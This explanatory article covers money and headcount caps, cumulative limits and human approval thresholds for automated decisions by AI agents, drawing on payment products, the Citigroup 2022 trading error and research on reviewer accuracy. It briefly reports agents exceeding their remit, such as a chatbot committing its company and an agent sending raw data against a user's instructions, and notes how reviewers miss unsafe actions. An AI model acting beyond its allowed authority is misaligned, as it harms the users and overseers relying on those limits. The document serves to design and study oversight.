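# Limits on the money and the number of people a single automated decision may affect

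## What is a cap on a single automated decision?

A cap on a single automated decision is a limit on how much money one decision by software may move, or how many people it may affect, before a person has to approve it. Companies put such caps on software that pays refunds, places trades, settles invoices or deletes user accounts. A shop applies the same idea when it lets a cashier refund a small purchase alone but requires a manager's approval for a large one. These caps now matter to many more organisations because of AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan steps and act through software tools, including payment tools.

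The example used throughout is an invented online retailer whose customer-service agent reads complaints, looks up orders and grants or refuses refunds. The agent makes 2,000 refund decisions a day. It may grant refunds of up to $500 on its own, and anything larger goes to an employee. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, and lists authorizing large refunds among the actions that should go to a human until there is more confidence in the agent.

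### The basic terms

An *automated decision* is a choice that software makes and carries out without a person approving it first, and that has an effect outside the system. The agent makes an automated decision when it refunds $40 for a broken lamp. Refusing the refund is also an automated decision, because the customer goes without the money. Looking up the order is not, because nothing outside the system changes. A $620 refund that the agent recommends and an employee approves is not an automated decision either.

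The *per-decision cap* is the most money or the largest number of people that one automated decision may affect without a person's approval. For the refund agent it is $500. A cap can work in two ways. A *hard block* rejects any decision above the figure, and neither the agent nor the employee handling the case can override it, so the $620 refund fails. An *approval threshold* sends the $620 refund to a person, who may grant it. The retailer uses an approval threshold. It could add a hard block at $5,000, so that the agent pays up to $500, an employee decides on refunds between $500 and $5,000, and the payment system rejects anything larger.

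A *headcount limit* caps the number of people a single decision may affect. It would rarely matter for refunds, since most concern one customer. But if a delivery company lost a lorry, the agent could issue a $4 credit to each of 3,000 customers with a single command. A $500 cap on each customer's credit would allow this, while a headcount limit of 50 would stop it.

Both kinds of cap apply to each decision separately, and neither restricts how many decisions the agent makes. The agent could issue 2,000 refunds of $500 in a day, a total of $1 million, with each refund within the cap. A *cumulative limit* is a ceiling on the total effect of all decisions within a set time window, such as $40,000 in refunds per 24 hours. The window can be a calendar day, which resets at midnight, or a rolling window, which covers the most recent 24 hours. With a calendar day, the agent could pay out $40,000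 just before midnight and another $40,000 just after, which a rolling window would prevent.

If the retailer runs four copies of the agent and all four draw on the same $40,000, they have a *shared budget*. This needs careful design, because two agents can each see the same last $400 and both spend it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, deals with this by checking the total and reserving the amount in one uninterrupted step. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, gives each agent a separate budget, and an agent that hands work to another transfers part of its own budget to it.

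### What a designer has to settle

To program a cap such as "no more than $500 per decision", a designer has to define the unit (what counts as one decision), the measure (what the limit counts) and the response (what happens when a decision exceeds the limit).

The effect of a cap on a single automated decision depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose a customer returns three faulty chairs at $300 each. If the cap applies to the whole order, the refund is one $900 decision, which exceeds the cap and goes to an employee. If it applies to each item, the agent makes three $300 decisions, each within the cap, and pays the full $900. In *Insuring Every Action*, a proposal for pricing the risk of each agent action before it happens, Chen (2026) says that a refund split into five smaller ones should not receive five unrelated budgets. The software that checks the payment therefore needs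 access to the history of earlier actions as well as the current request.

Payment companies have also had to decide what counts as a single transaction. Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged digital token USDC, offers wallets from which an agent can spend. To swap one token for another, the owner first approves a withdrawal by the program that carries out the exchange, and the exchange follows. Circle counts the full approved amount against the limit at the approval step only, so the swap counts once. An agent that approves more than it needs uses up its limit faster. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase checks edited orders as well as new ones, so an agent can't avoid the limit by placing a $50 order and then changing it to $5,000. If a payment request times out, Coinbase tells agents to resend it with the same identifying key, because a new key can put a second hold on the money for the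 same payment.

A cap is usually set in money, but even then it must specify which amounts count. A $480 refund with a $30 return label could count as $480 or $510. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, without fees, so an order to buy at the market price can end up costing more than the amount checked against the limit. If a limit applies and Coinbase cannot value the order, it refuses the order.

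A limit on money paid out also counts a refusal as $0. If the agent denies a legitimate $400 claim, the cap doesn't apply, even though the customer is $400 worse off. Chen encountered this problem when simulating a refund agent, and charged the simulated company for wrongful denials as well as wrongful payments. Without that charge, a filter that blocked everything would have scored as perfectly safe.

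Some designers use a severity score instead of a raw amount, or alongside one. OpenAI suggests rating each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Chen sorts actions into seven classes. A refund at or below a fixed monetary cap falls in a low class and needs no approval. A larger refund falls in a high class, and if it exceeds the remaining risk budget, the software queues a draft for human approval. Sending an email to a customer has its own class, regardless of the sum involved, because it commits the company to an outsider and cannot be unsent. Chen also keeps the cap fixed when the overall budget grows, so that large refunds are not reclassified as small ones.

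When a decision exceeds the limit, the software can block it, ask a person, or allow it and flag it for later review. Current tools commonly support all three. Anthropic's agent toolkit, for instance, lets developers attach code that blocks an operation, requires human approval or logs the call for audit. Allowing and flagging a decision does not count as a cap under the definition above. If the $620 refund goes through tonight and an employee reads about it on Monday, the retailer only has a record of it.

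Asking a person does not have to bring everything to a halt. In the approach that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes for long tasks, the agent pauses, notifies someone by email or chat, and resumes once the approval arrives. The same textbook writes the decision to ask as a formula, with the money limit as one condition of three:

escalate if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

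Here p is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest probability the designer will accept, and B is the agent's autonomous spending limit. If B is $500, the agent may still refer a $40 refund to a person because it is unsure the refund will succeed or because the payment cannot be reversed.

How much freedom a money limit gives an agent depends on the rules around it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a sample policy that covers 84 possible situations. The agent may act alone in 7 of them, a human reviews the action in 42, and the software denies it in 35. Even when the instruction comes from a trusted source, the value threshold decides the outcome only for updates to records. The agent may read and draft alone at any value, and a human must review every order, payment and deletion because it is irreversible. Under that policy,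 the refund agent could not pay any refund alone, and the retailer would need enough staff to review them all.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose one of the retailer's rules allows any refund up to $500, while another sends refunds above $100 to an employee if the customer's account is new. A new customer asks for $300. When a general limit and a narrower one both apply, Circle's system uses the stricter one, and by that principle the request would go to the employee. Under *AESP*, one permissive rule is enough, so the refund would go through. Fireblocks, which provides custody and payment systems for digital assets, checks rules in order and applies the first that matches, so the outcome would depend on which rule the retailer had listed first. Fireblocks advises its customers to put the more restrictive rules first.

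### Limits in current products

In June 2026, Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which connects an AI agent to a customer's account so that it can trade and pay. Coinbase promised a maximum trade size and spending rules "soon", and announced them as Agent Controls on 11 November 2026. The customer can set a per-decision cap, which is the maximum value of a single order in US dollars, and a cumulative limit, which is the maximum value of all orders over a rolling 24 hours. Both have a hard block, so Coinbase refuses an order that would exceed either one, and the error message gives the amount still available.

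The third control is an automatic stop. The customer picks a percentage loss, and if the portfolio loses more than that, the agent places no more trades until the customer turns trading back on in the app, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). The Paypers, a payments news site, gives the example of a 5% threshold alongside a $100 cap per order. The stop depends on the portfolio's overall loss rather than the size of any order, so either a long run of small losing trades or one bad large trade can trigger it.

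All of this runs on Coinbase's servers. The agent can read its limits but cannot change them, because changing them requires the customer's own login. An agent can always cancel an order, and the spend limits do not apply to moving funds between the customer's own portfolios or to closing a position. Closing is presumably exempt so that a customer is not stuck in a losing trade once the allowance is used up.

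Coinbase sets a separate limit of 5 USDC on each payment an agent makes for market data or research through x402, a protocol for paying for web resources request by request. The customer can lower the limit for a request but cannot raise it. Coinbase also warns that its servers do not enforce a total spending limit given to the agent as an instruction.

When a customer sets a general limit, Circle asks for four figures: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. No figure may be larger than the one after it. Circle rejects requests that exceed a limit, and it confirms changes to the limits with a one-time code sent by email. If the customer has set no limits, the default is 100 USDC a month. This default is cumulative, so a single payment of 100 USDC would use up the whole month's allowance.

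Coinbase, by contrast, does not cap orders unless the customer sets limits. Fireblocks falls between the two. Its default rules allow transfers of any amount to addresses the customer has approved in advance, and block anything that no rule expressly allows.

For agents that pay through x402, Fireblocks' *x402 agent* documentation recommends much tighter limits: a cap of around 1 USDC on each payment, an hourly or daily ceiling, and a designated person who uses a phone app to approve anything above a threshold. It also recommends requiring two people to change the rules. The agent software has no spending limit of its own, and Fireblocks tells customers to rely on the rules on Fireblocks' side, which hold even if someone takes over the computer the agent runs on. It also suggests keeping little money in the agent's account and topping it up on a schedule, which limits how much the agent can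 spend between top-ups.

These products have no setting for the number of people affected. A Fireblocks rule can refer to who started a transaction, its source and destination, the asset and the amount. The spending limits at Coinbase and Circle also apply to money. Research does include limits on the number of people. One of Chen's baselines is a fixed limit on a single quantity, such as the length of a recipient list, the sum of money or the number of database rows.

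The closest everyday example comes from office administration. Microsoft Entra Connect Sync copies a company's directory of user accounts to Microsoft's cloud, and a mistake in its settings can delete a whole department's accounts at once. By default, the software therefore stops any export that contains more than 500 deletions, which Microsoft describes as protection against accidental changes that would affect many users. It halts before deleting anything and emails a warning, and Microsoft advises customers to adjust the limit to the size of their organisation. A related Microsoft service uses an approval threshold instead, holding the deletions in quarantine until an administrator allows or rejects them. However, the count is of directory objects rather than people, so a deleted group adds one to the total whether it had two members or two thousand.

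## Why limit each decision and not only the system as a whole?

A limit on the whole system still allows one very bad decision. If the online retailer's only control were its $40,000 daily limit on refunds, the agent could misread an order and send the entire $40,000 to one customer. The $500 cap prevents this, and the software only has to compare two numbers before each payment.

Organisations limited single decisions long before software made any of them, and several of the arguments for the practice come from there.

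### Delegated authority

The people who run a large organisation can't examine every purchase, so they let each grade of staff commit money up to a set sum. A team leader might sign for $1,000 and a department head for $50,000, while anything larger goes to the board. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, once had to consent to every line of government spending. According to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025), it later let each department spend below a set limit without asking. US government employees who hold purchase cards have one limit per purchase and another per month, and GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, allows neither to exceed the authority delegated to the cardholder.

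The economic argument for limiting each decision is that checking takes time. *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) models a company whose senior managers can investigate a proposed project at a cost. The more an investigation costs, the more decisions they leave to the level below. *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* (2011) surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs, whose answers fit the model fairly well. Chief executives delegated more when the firm was large or complex, and less when they knew a project particularly well.

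A cap is meant to save human attention for the largest cases, but it does so only if few enough cases exceed it. In 2023–24 Britain's housing ministry had a limit of £10 million, which meant that 94% of its activity needed Treasury approval. This often added six weeks or more, and the Office for Value for Money saw no evidence that the extra control added any value. In 2024 the Cabinet Office received 246 requests to hire contractors at more than £1,000 a day, and approved all of them. The Office for Value for Money took this as a sign that departments were already deciding well, but the same result would be expected if the reviewers had stopped looking hard. An employee at the retailer can read 20 large refund requests a day with some care, but given 600, the same employee will mostly just click "approve".

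Caps also make it clearer who authorised what. If the operations manager sets the agent's cap at $500, the manager is responsible for a mistaken $480 refund, and the employee who approves a $620 refund is responsible for that one. The arrangement works best with a single approver. Britain's tax authority had to take a group of computer and customer-service programmes through up to 40 approval and assurance points, and the Office concluded that such overlapping controls make it unclear who made the final decision.

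It also matters who can change the cap. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citigroup's London trading business changed the maximum size in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the approval the bank's procedures required, not knowing they needed it (Prudential Regulation Authority, *Final Notice*, 2024). Only 31 of the changes were increases, but if users can raise a limit themselves, the limit is weak evidence that anyone senior agreed to the risk.

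### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

Delegating to staff relies on people working slowly. A customer-service employee might handle 40 refunds a day, and a manager would probably notice if the number doubled. The refund agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and can make them overnight. In May 2021 a fault caused Citigroup's software to turn one client's share order into a stream of about 600 orders a second. A bug had disabled the check for duplicates, and the software had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff stopped it. A limit on the size of each order does not address this kind of fault.

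Staff are also expected to notice when a small decision will lead to many others. British departments may never approve "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending on their own, however small the sum. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) defines repercussive spending as spending that may set a precedent or create expectations of more. Its examples include settling a compensation claim in a way that may lead to further claims. Departments must also compare a project's whole-life cost, not just the first payment, with the limit.

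Suppose a customer complains that a lamp came with the wrong plug, and the agent refunds $45. If the retailer has sold 3,000 of these lamps, the agent has in effect decided how to handle $135,000 of possible refunds. An official applying the Treasury's rules would have to refer the case upwards, but the agent's software pays because $45 is below the $500 limit. The retailer could add a rule that sends the third complaint about the same product to an employee, but the software would then need a record of earlier complaints.

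The person or system with the authority may also have the wrong goals. Harris and Raviv assume that the junior manager's preferences are similar, but not identical, to the senior manager's. Officials also have a reason to be careful, because HM Treasury requires an annual review of the limits and can withdraw a department's authority if it is dissatisfied with how the department uses it. The retailer can likewise lower its agent's cap, but the prospect of a lower cap may not make the agent more careful.

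*Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) models a division manager who wants to build an empire and knows more about the available projects than headquarters, which can audit each project at a cost. Under certain conditions, headquarters does best by setting a size threshold, below which the manager decides alone, and a spending account that pays for those smaller projects and refills over time. A company that gives its agent a per-decision cap but no cumulative limit has copied only the threshold.

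### Size and confidence

Some of the reasons for a cap apply more strongly to software than to people. A refund request includes an amount, so the payment system can check it against the cap before any money moves. It is much harder to establish whether the customer deserves the refund, and the retailer may not find out for weeks. The check also needs no information about other decisions. Four copies of the agent can each apply the $500 cap without communicating, and the cap still works if the database of past refunds is down. A shared budget would require the copies to communicate and the database to be running. The drawback of a cap is that it cannot detect the lamp problem, because it checks each $45 refund separately.

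Many designers would rather rely on how sure the model is, and have it refer doubtful cases to a person. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that this cannot replace a cap. A confidence threshold governs how sure the model must be before it acts, whereas a ceiling on actions governs how much damage one wrong action can do. A model can be confident and wrong, for example when it reads an ambiguous message as permission for something the customer never wanted. No confidence threshold will catch that error. Their rule for the ceiling is:

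the agent may carry out action a alone if and only if v(a) ≤ κ(s)

Here v(a) is the size of the action's consequences, usually in money, and κ(s) is the ceiling for agent s in a given context. The formula does not include the model's confidence. The refund agent's ceiling is $500, so a $620 refund goes to an employee for approval even if the model is certain. Aldridge and Krawciw chose an approval threshold over a hard block because automatic refusal can also harm the customer.

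A confidence threshold and a money ceiling catch different mistakes. Suppose the agent is 97% confident in each of 100 refunds, and its confidence is accurate, so three are wrong. Those three mistakes cost $120 if each refund is $40, but $14,400 if each is $4,800, and a 95% confidence threshold would let them all through in either case. But a ceiling wouldn't stop a $40 refund that the agent gives at most a 50% chance of being correct. The escalation formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore includes both a test of the probability of success and a money limit.

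People who are trying to cheat can also learn to get around a confidence score. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that fraudsters can probe a fraud-detection score by watching which transactions it lets through. They recommend basing such controls on signals from inside the model that outsiders never see. Fraudsters can learn a $500 cap too, but they still gain at most $500 per attempt.

The rule leaves much for the organisation to decide. Suspending an account or sharing a customer's data has no price, so Aldridge and Krawciw want organisations to score such actions on their own severity scale and apply the ceiling to the score. They would give a lower ceiling to an agent that acts directly than to one that drafts actions for a person to confirm. They also want people outside the development team to set and review the ceiling, since a team judged on how well the agent handles conversations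 shouldn't decide alone how much money the agent can spend.

The paper simulates other parts of its framework but supports the ceiling only by argument, citing publicised incidents in which a chatbot committed its company to something outside the chatbot's remit and the company had to honour it. Those incidents fit only loosely, because a chatbot that promises a refund has not paid one. The ceiling applies to such promises only if the organisation counts them as actions and can put a value on them.

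### Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022

The best-documented test of a limit on single decisions came from a person's typing error, not from an AI agent. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. One unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so the order system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

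Besides hard blocks, the system had "soft blocks", which were warnings that traders could override. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reports that a single pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode the soft ones. The hard blocks set a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares on each stock order separately, and they cancelled 58 orders. The rest went to an algorithm that sells in small pieces over the day.

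| What happened to the orders | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by the hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07, about eleven minutes after the warnings appeared, and cancelled the orders at 09:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large banks and investment firms, fined it £33,880,000. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic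 trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of the basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but nobody had extended it to London. The limit did not need to be precise, since $4 billion is about 69 times the intended trade and the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. Mistakes such as filling in the wrong field or misplacing a decimal point tend to produce very large errors, so even a high limit catches them.

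Citigroup's existing limit was on the wrong unit. The bank treated each stock order as a separate decision, so 291 orders together worth $196 billion passed. Three days after the error, Citigroup cut the limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million, but a basket of 349 orders, each just below the new limit, could still have been worth $87 billion. On 13 May the bank added a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion.

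The case also shows that a system cannot always measure the size of an action in advance. London had a soft block on baskets above $100 million, and the mistaken basket triggered it. But because a price feed was unavailable, the block produced only a warning that the system could not find the basket's value. The missing feed also made the field that the trader checked show minus 58 million, which looked right, although other fields on the screen showed the true total. A cap therefore needs a rule for actions that the software cannot value. Coinbase's practice of refusing such orders would have stopped this one.

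Human review also failed. After the trader dismissed the warnings, a final confirmation window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Two monitoring teams also failed to stop the orders. One received 284 alerts about individual orders above $25 million and escalated none. An approval threshold offers more protection if the approver is someone other than the requester, as at the retailer, where an employee reviews what the agent proposes, but it still depends on the approver reading the number.

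### False comfort

A cap can make people feel safer than they are. Once a limit is in place, managers may put less effort into monitoring or stop asking how much the system could lose in total. Citigroup's records offer some support for this. In June 2018 its internal auditors examined 19 controls in the business that included the London desk. They judged four of them badly designed but found all 19 to be operating effectively, and they attributed the problems partly to over-reliance on controls that reduced only part of a risk. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the bank raised the price move that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error in 2022, when the old one would have suspended more of the orders. These findings come from one bank and don't establish that having a limit made anyone careless.

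The reply is that a per-decision cap is meant only to limit single large errors and shouldn't be faulted for missing other kinds. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, suffered huge losses in 2012 from a flood of orders, which is a problem for a different control to address. Aldridge and Krawciw accept that their own ceiling has the same limitation, and they add a second ceiling on the running total. This is a good answer, but it helps only if the people who rely on the cap also understand what it is for. A finance director might believe that the refund agent can lose at most $500 a day, when $500 is the cap on each of its 2,000 daily decisions. With no cumulative limit, it could lose $1 million a day.

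## How is the money limit chosen?

A company can set a limit such as the retailer's $500 cap by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents, by counting how many reviews its staff can do, by copying a limit it already has, or by scoring each kind of action for risk. It can also start from the total it could afford to lose and work backwards to a limit for each decision.

Good evidence of what companies do is hard to find. In a LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88% of the finance professionals who replied reported no working governance framework for AI agents, but respondents chose whether to take part. Of 75 large US money managers whose regulatory filings disclosed AI use, only 24 reported a formal governance policy. Neither figure shows how firms with limits chose them. Turan (2026) writes in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that people usually set approval rules by intuition,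 but cites no survey.

### Cost against benefit

A review is worth doing if it prevents at least as much loss, on average, as it costs. Let v be the size of a refund, p the share of refunds the agent gets wrong, d the share of those mistakes that a reviewer catches, and r the cost of one review. A review then saves p × d × v on average, and it pays for itself once v reaches the threshold v*:

v* = r / (p · d)

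Suppose a review costs $8 in staff time, the agent is wrong 2% of the time, and the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. The threshold is then $8 / (0.02 × 0.8) = $500. On average, reviewing a $500 refund saves $8, which is what the review costs. Reviewing a $100 refund saves $1.60, and reviewing a $2,000 refund saves $32.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| A review costs $16 instead of $8 | $1,000 |
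| The agent is wrong 4% of the time instead of 2% | $250 |
| The agent is wrong 0.5% of the time instead of 2% | $2,000 |
| The reviewer catches 40% of mistakes instead of 80% | $1,000 |

In the last row, worse reviewers lead to a looser limit because a review that rarely finds mistakes isn't worth paying for. Those mistakes still happen, so a retailer with poor reviewers should improve the reviews or let the agent do less, rather than simply raise the cap.

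Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) apply the same reasoning to bank fraud in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*. They conclude that a bank should act on a transfer when the estimated probability of fraud exceeds the cost of acting divided by the amount. In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraud, and acting on it costs €10. Letting it through would lose €100 on average, so the bank should stop it even though it is probably legitimate. Their formula has no d because they assume that acting on a fraudulent transfer always prevents the loss.

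They also estimate the probability for each transfer, and the retailer could do something similar. If the agent is wrong in 8% of refunds to new accounts but only 0.5% of refunds to long-standing customers, the thresholds are $125 and $2,000. A single $500 cap is too high for new accounts and too low for long-standing customers. But separate thresholds work only if the estimates are accurate, meaning, for example, that about one in ten transfers with an estimated 10% risk is fraudulent.

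*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents, which is to step in when the expected loss avoided is at least as large as the extra cost of stepping in. In a test on 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, the rule selected 18.8% of the runs for review, while a method that used an AI panel selected 51.3%. The average loss in the worst 5% of runs was about $3,100 under both methods. The dollar amounts are estimates from publicly reported incidents, because no insurer yet has a history of settled claims for AI agents. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing carefully which runs to review than for any particular limit.

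The retailer can work out r from wages. To estimate p, it can thoroughly check a random sample of refunds. If it finds no mistakes in 150 refunds, the true error rate is probably below 2%. For v, it should count only the money it couldn't get back after a mistake. The formula treats one loss of $50,000 the same as 1,000 losses of $50, so a company also needs a hard block if a single large loss could ruin it.

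### Reviewer capacity

The retailer could instead start from the staff it has. If three employees can each review 20 requests a day with care, they can take 60 of the day's 2,000 requests, or 3%. The retailer sorts its past requests by size and finds the amount that only 3% of them exceed. In symbols, it picks the limit v so that

N × S(v) = C

where N is the number of decisions a day, S(v) is the share of them larger than v, and C is the number of reviews the staff can do.

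This keeps the queue manageable, but the limit isn't based on risk. Comparing it with the limit from the cost formula shows whether the retailer has the right number of reviewers. Suppose capacity gives a limit of $900 and the formula gives $500. Reviewing a $700 refund would save $11.20 and cost $8, so the retailer should hire another reviewer. If capacity gave a limit of $300, the staff would be spending $8 to save $4.80 on the smallest refunds they reviewed, and their time would be better spent on other work.

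The number of refund requests also varies. If it doubles before Christmas, 120 requests a day will be for amounts above the limit. Leaving some spare capacity or letting large refunds wait is safer than raising the limit as the queue grows, which would make the retailer's controls weakest on its busiest days.

Some researchers have tried to get more out of the same number of reviewers. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, estimated how likely each of nine simulated fraud analysts was to be wrong about each alert, then assigned the alerts to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. This cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, also accounted for tiredness. Their simulated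 experts improve during a short warm-up and then get worse as cases accumulate, and the software learns when to stop sending them work. The paper cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when a typical day had 50.

### Copying an existing limit

Many companies already have a limit for staff. If the retailer's customer-service employees may refund up to $200 without asking a manager, the simplest choice is to give the agent the same $200. Managers understand the figure, and nobody has to estimate an error rate. But the agent may not make mistakes as often as the staff do. If $200 was about right for them, and reviews cost the same and work equally well, the cost formula gives a conversion:

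agent's limit = staff limit × (staff error rate ÷ agent's error rate)

If employees are wrong in 1% of refunds and the agent in 4%, the agent's limit should be $50. If the agent is wrong in 0.5%, its limit should be $400. These limits adjust for the risk of each refund but not for the agent's much larger number of refunds.

The retailer could also set the limit just above the usual range of its past transactions. If 99% of past refunds were below $350, a limit of $350 would stop a misplaced decimal point from turning a $45 refund into $450. But past refunds include mistakes, so if staff have been overpaying for years, the limit will allow the agent to overpay too. The limit also goes out of date when prices rise or the shop starts selling more expensive goods.

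The company can start with any of these figures and revise it later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The retailer might start at $50 and raise the limit every month that the audits go well. But a good record on $50 refunds is weak evidence of reliability on $2,000 refunds, which may involve different products and more determined fraudsters. The employees' reviews of larger requests would be better evidence.

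### Why face value can mislead

All of these methods rely on the amount, but two decisions for the same amount can carry very different risks. If an agent drafts an order for $10,000 of stock that the company can cancel for free, the company risks very little. If the agent signs a $10,000 contract, the company has to pay or break it. The draft doesn't need a review just because of its size, and the contract may need one even if the usual limit is $20,000.

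Small amounts can also be a sign of fraud. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that a system that considers only the value of each transaction may miss the early frauds on a stolen card.

The same sum also matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that the effect of a gain or loss depends on its proportion of the person's money. On that assumption, wrongly refusing a $400 refund hurts a customer with $1,000 about 64 times as much as it hurts one with $50,000, although the retailer's accounts show the same amount for both.

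One remedy is to give refusals their own limit, where v is what the customer loses. If the agent is wrong in 5% of refusals and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is $200. The agent could then grant refunds of up to $500 on its own but would need approval to refuse a refund above $200. The retailer would rarely know how much money a customer has, and asking would be intrusive, so the practical way to protect poorer customers is to set a low limit on refusals for everyone.

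### Scoring

A scoring method is meant to account for risks that the amount of money doesn't reflect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should determine how far a company automates an action: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly someone has to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. It ranks reversibility as the most important. For AI agents in finance, *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) rates the worst potential harm from 1 to 10 and the agent's autonomy from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. It also puts each of the agent's tools into one of four severity classes and caps the total for tools, so that an agent with many harmless tools isn't placed in a higher risk tier than its actions justify.

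How a designer combines the ratings matters as much as what the ratings measure. If the designer adds them together, an action that anyone can undo may still score high because it involves a lot of money. Xu and colleagues instead multiply by irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero however large the account. When they removed irreversibility from the score, the correlation between its ranking of risks and the reference ranking fell from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than from removing any other property.

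The retailer could turn such scores into money limits, for example $2,000 for actions it can reverse the same day, $500 for those it can partly reverse and $50 for those it can't reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which sorts actions by reversibility and impact, warns against having too few or too many categories, because too few cause the software to block safe actions and too many are a burden to maintain.

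*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI lab of the bank Santander, has the most detailed scheme. It scores whole jobs rather than single decisions, so it can help a company decide whether to use an agent at all but doesn't produce a spending limit. Automating the job must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The job is then scored from 0 to 1 on each of four risks: losing know-how that nobody has written down, losing the ability to cope when systems fail, breaching present or future regulation, and losing trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them keeps a person in the job or in a supervising role. A job that scores below 0.70 on all four still needs a supervisor if its weighted average is 0.60 or more, with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15.

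They tested how far a threshold could rise before the recommendation changed. It could rise by 14.3% for senior architecture reviews, which scored 0.80 on unwritten know-how, by 17.1% for handling production incidents, and by 18.6% for coaching managers. Invoice entry scored at most 0.23 on any risk, so no weighting could bring its average to 0.60.

The test gives some reason to trust the thresholds, but not the scores. The four jobs are simplified examples, and many of the inputs are ratings from 1 to 5 that two analysts might score differently. The lab has not measured how often analysts disagree, and it has no results yet from comparing its recommendations with the outcomes of past automation decisions. The lab's own experts agreed on the weights, which are not official Santander policy.

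### How many mistakes do reviewers catch?

The 80% figure in the cost formula is probably optimistic. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people can't oversee algorithms reliably. They accept wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training people and telling them to check the system did not eliminate the problem, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

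Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, that nobody can check at the time. A refund decision is easier to check, because the reviewer can look at the order, the photograph and the returns policy. There are also exceptions, such as the staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool. So d could be higher for refunds than for criminal sentencing, but a company shouldn't assume so without testing.

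A newer experiment, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what an agent's supervisor does. In it, 80 volunteers were each asked to approve or reject 12 agent actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attached a file built from the raw invoices. The file name and recipient looked fine, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by knowing what the agent had done earlier.

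| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

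With the short description, reviewers caught 45% of the unsafe actions. If the retailer's reviewers did equally well, its threshold would be about $890. With the best display, reviewers caught about 76%, which would lower the threshold to about $530. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranges from a drop of 19.7 percentage points in unsafe approvals to a rise of 3.8.

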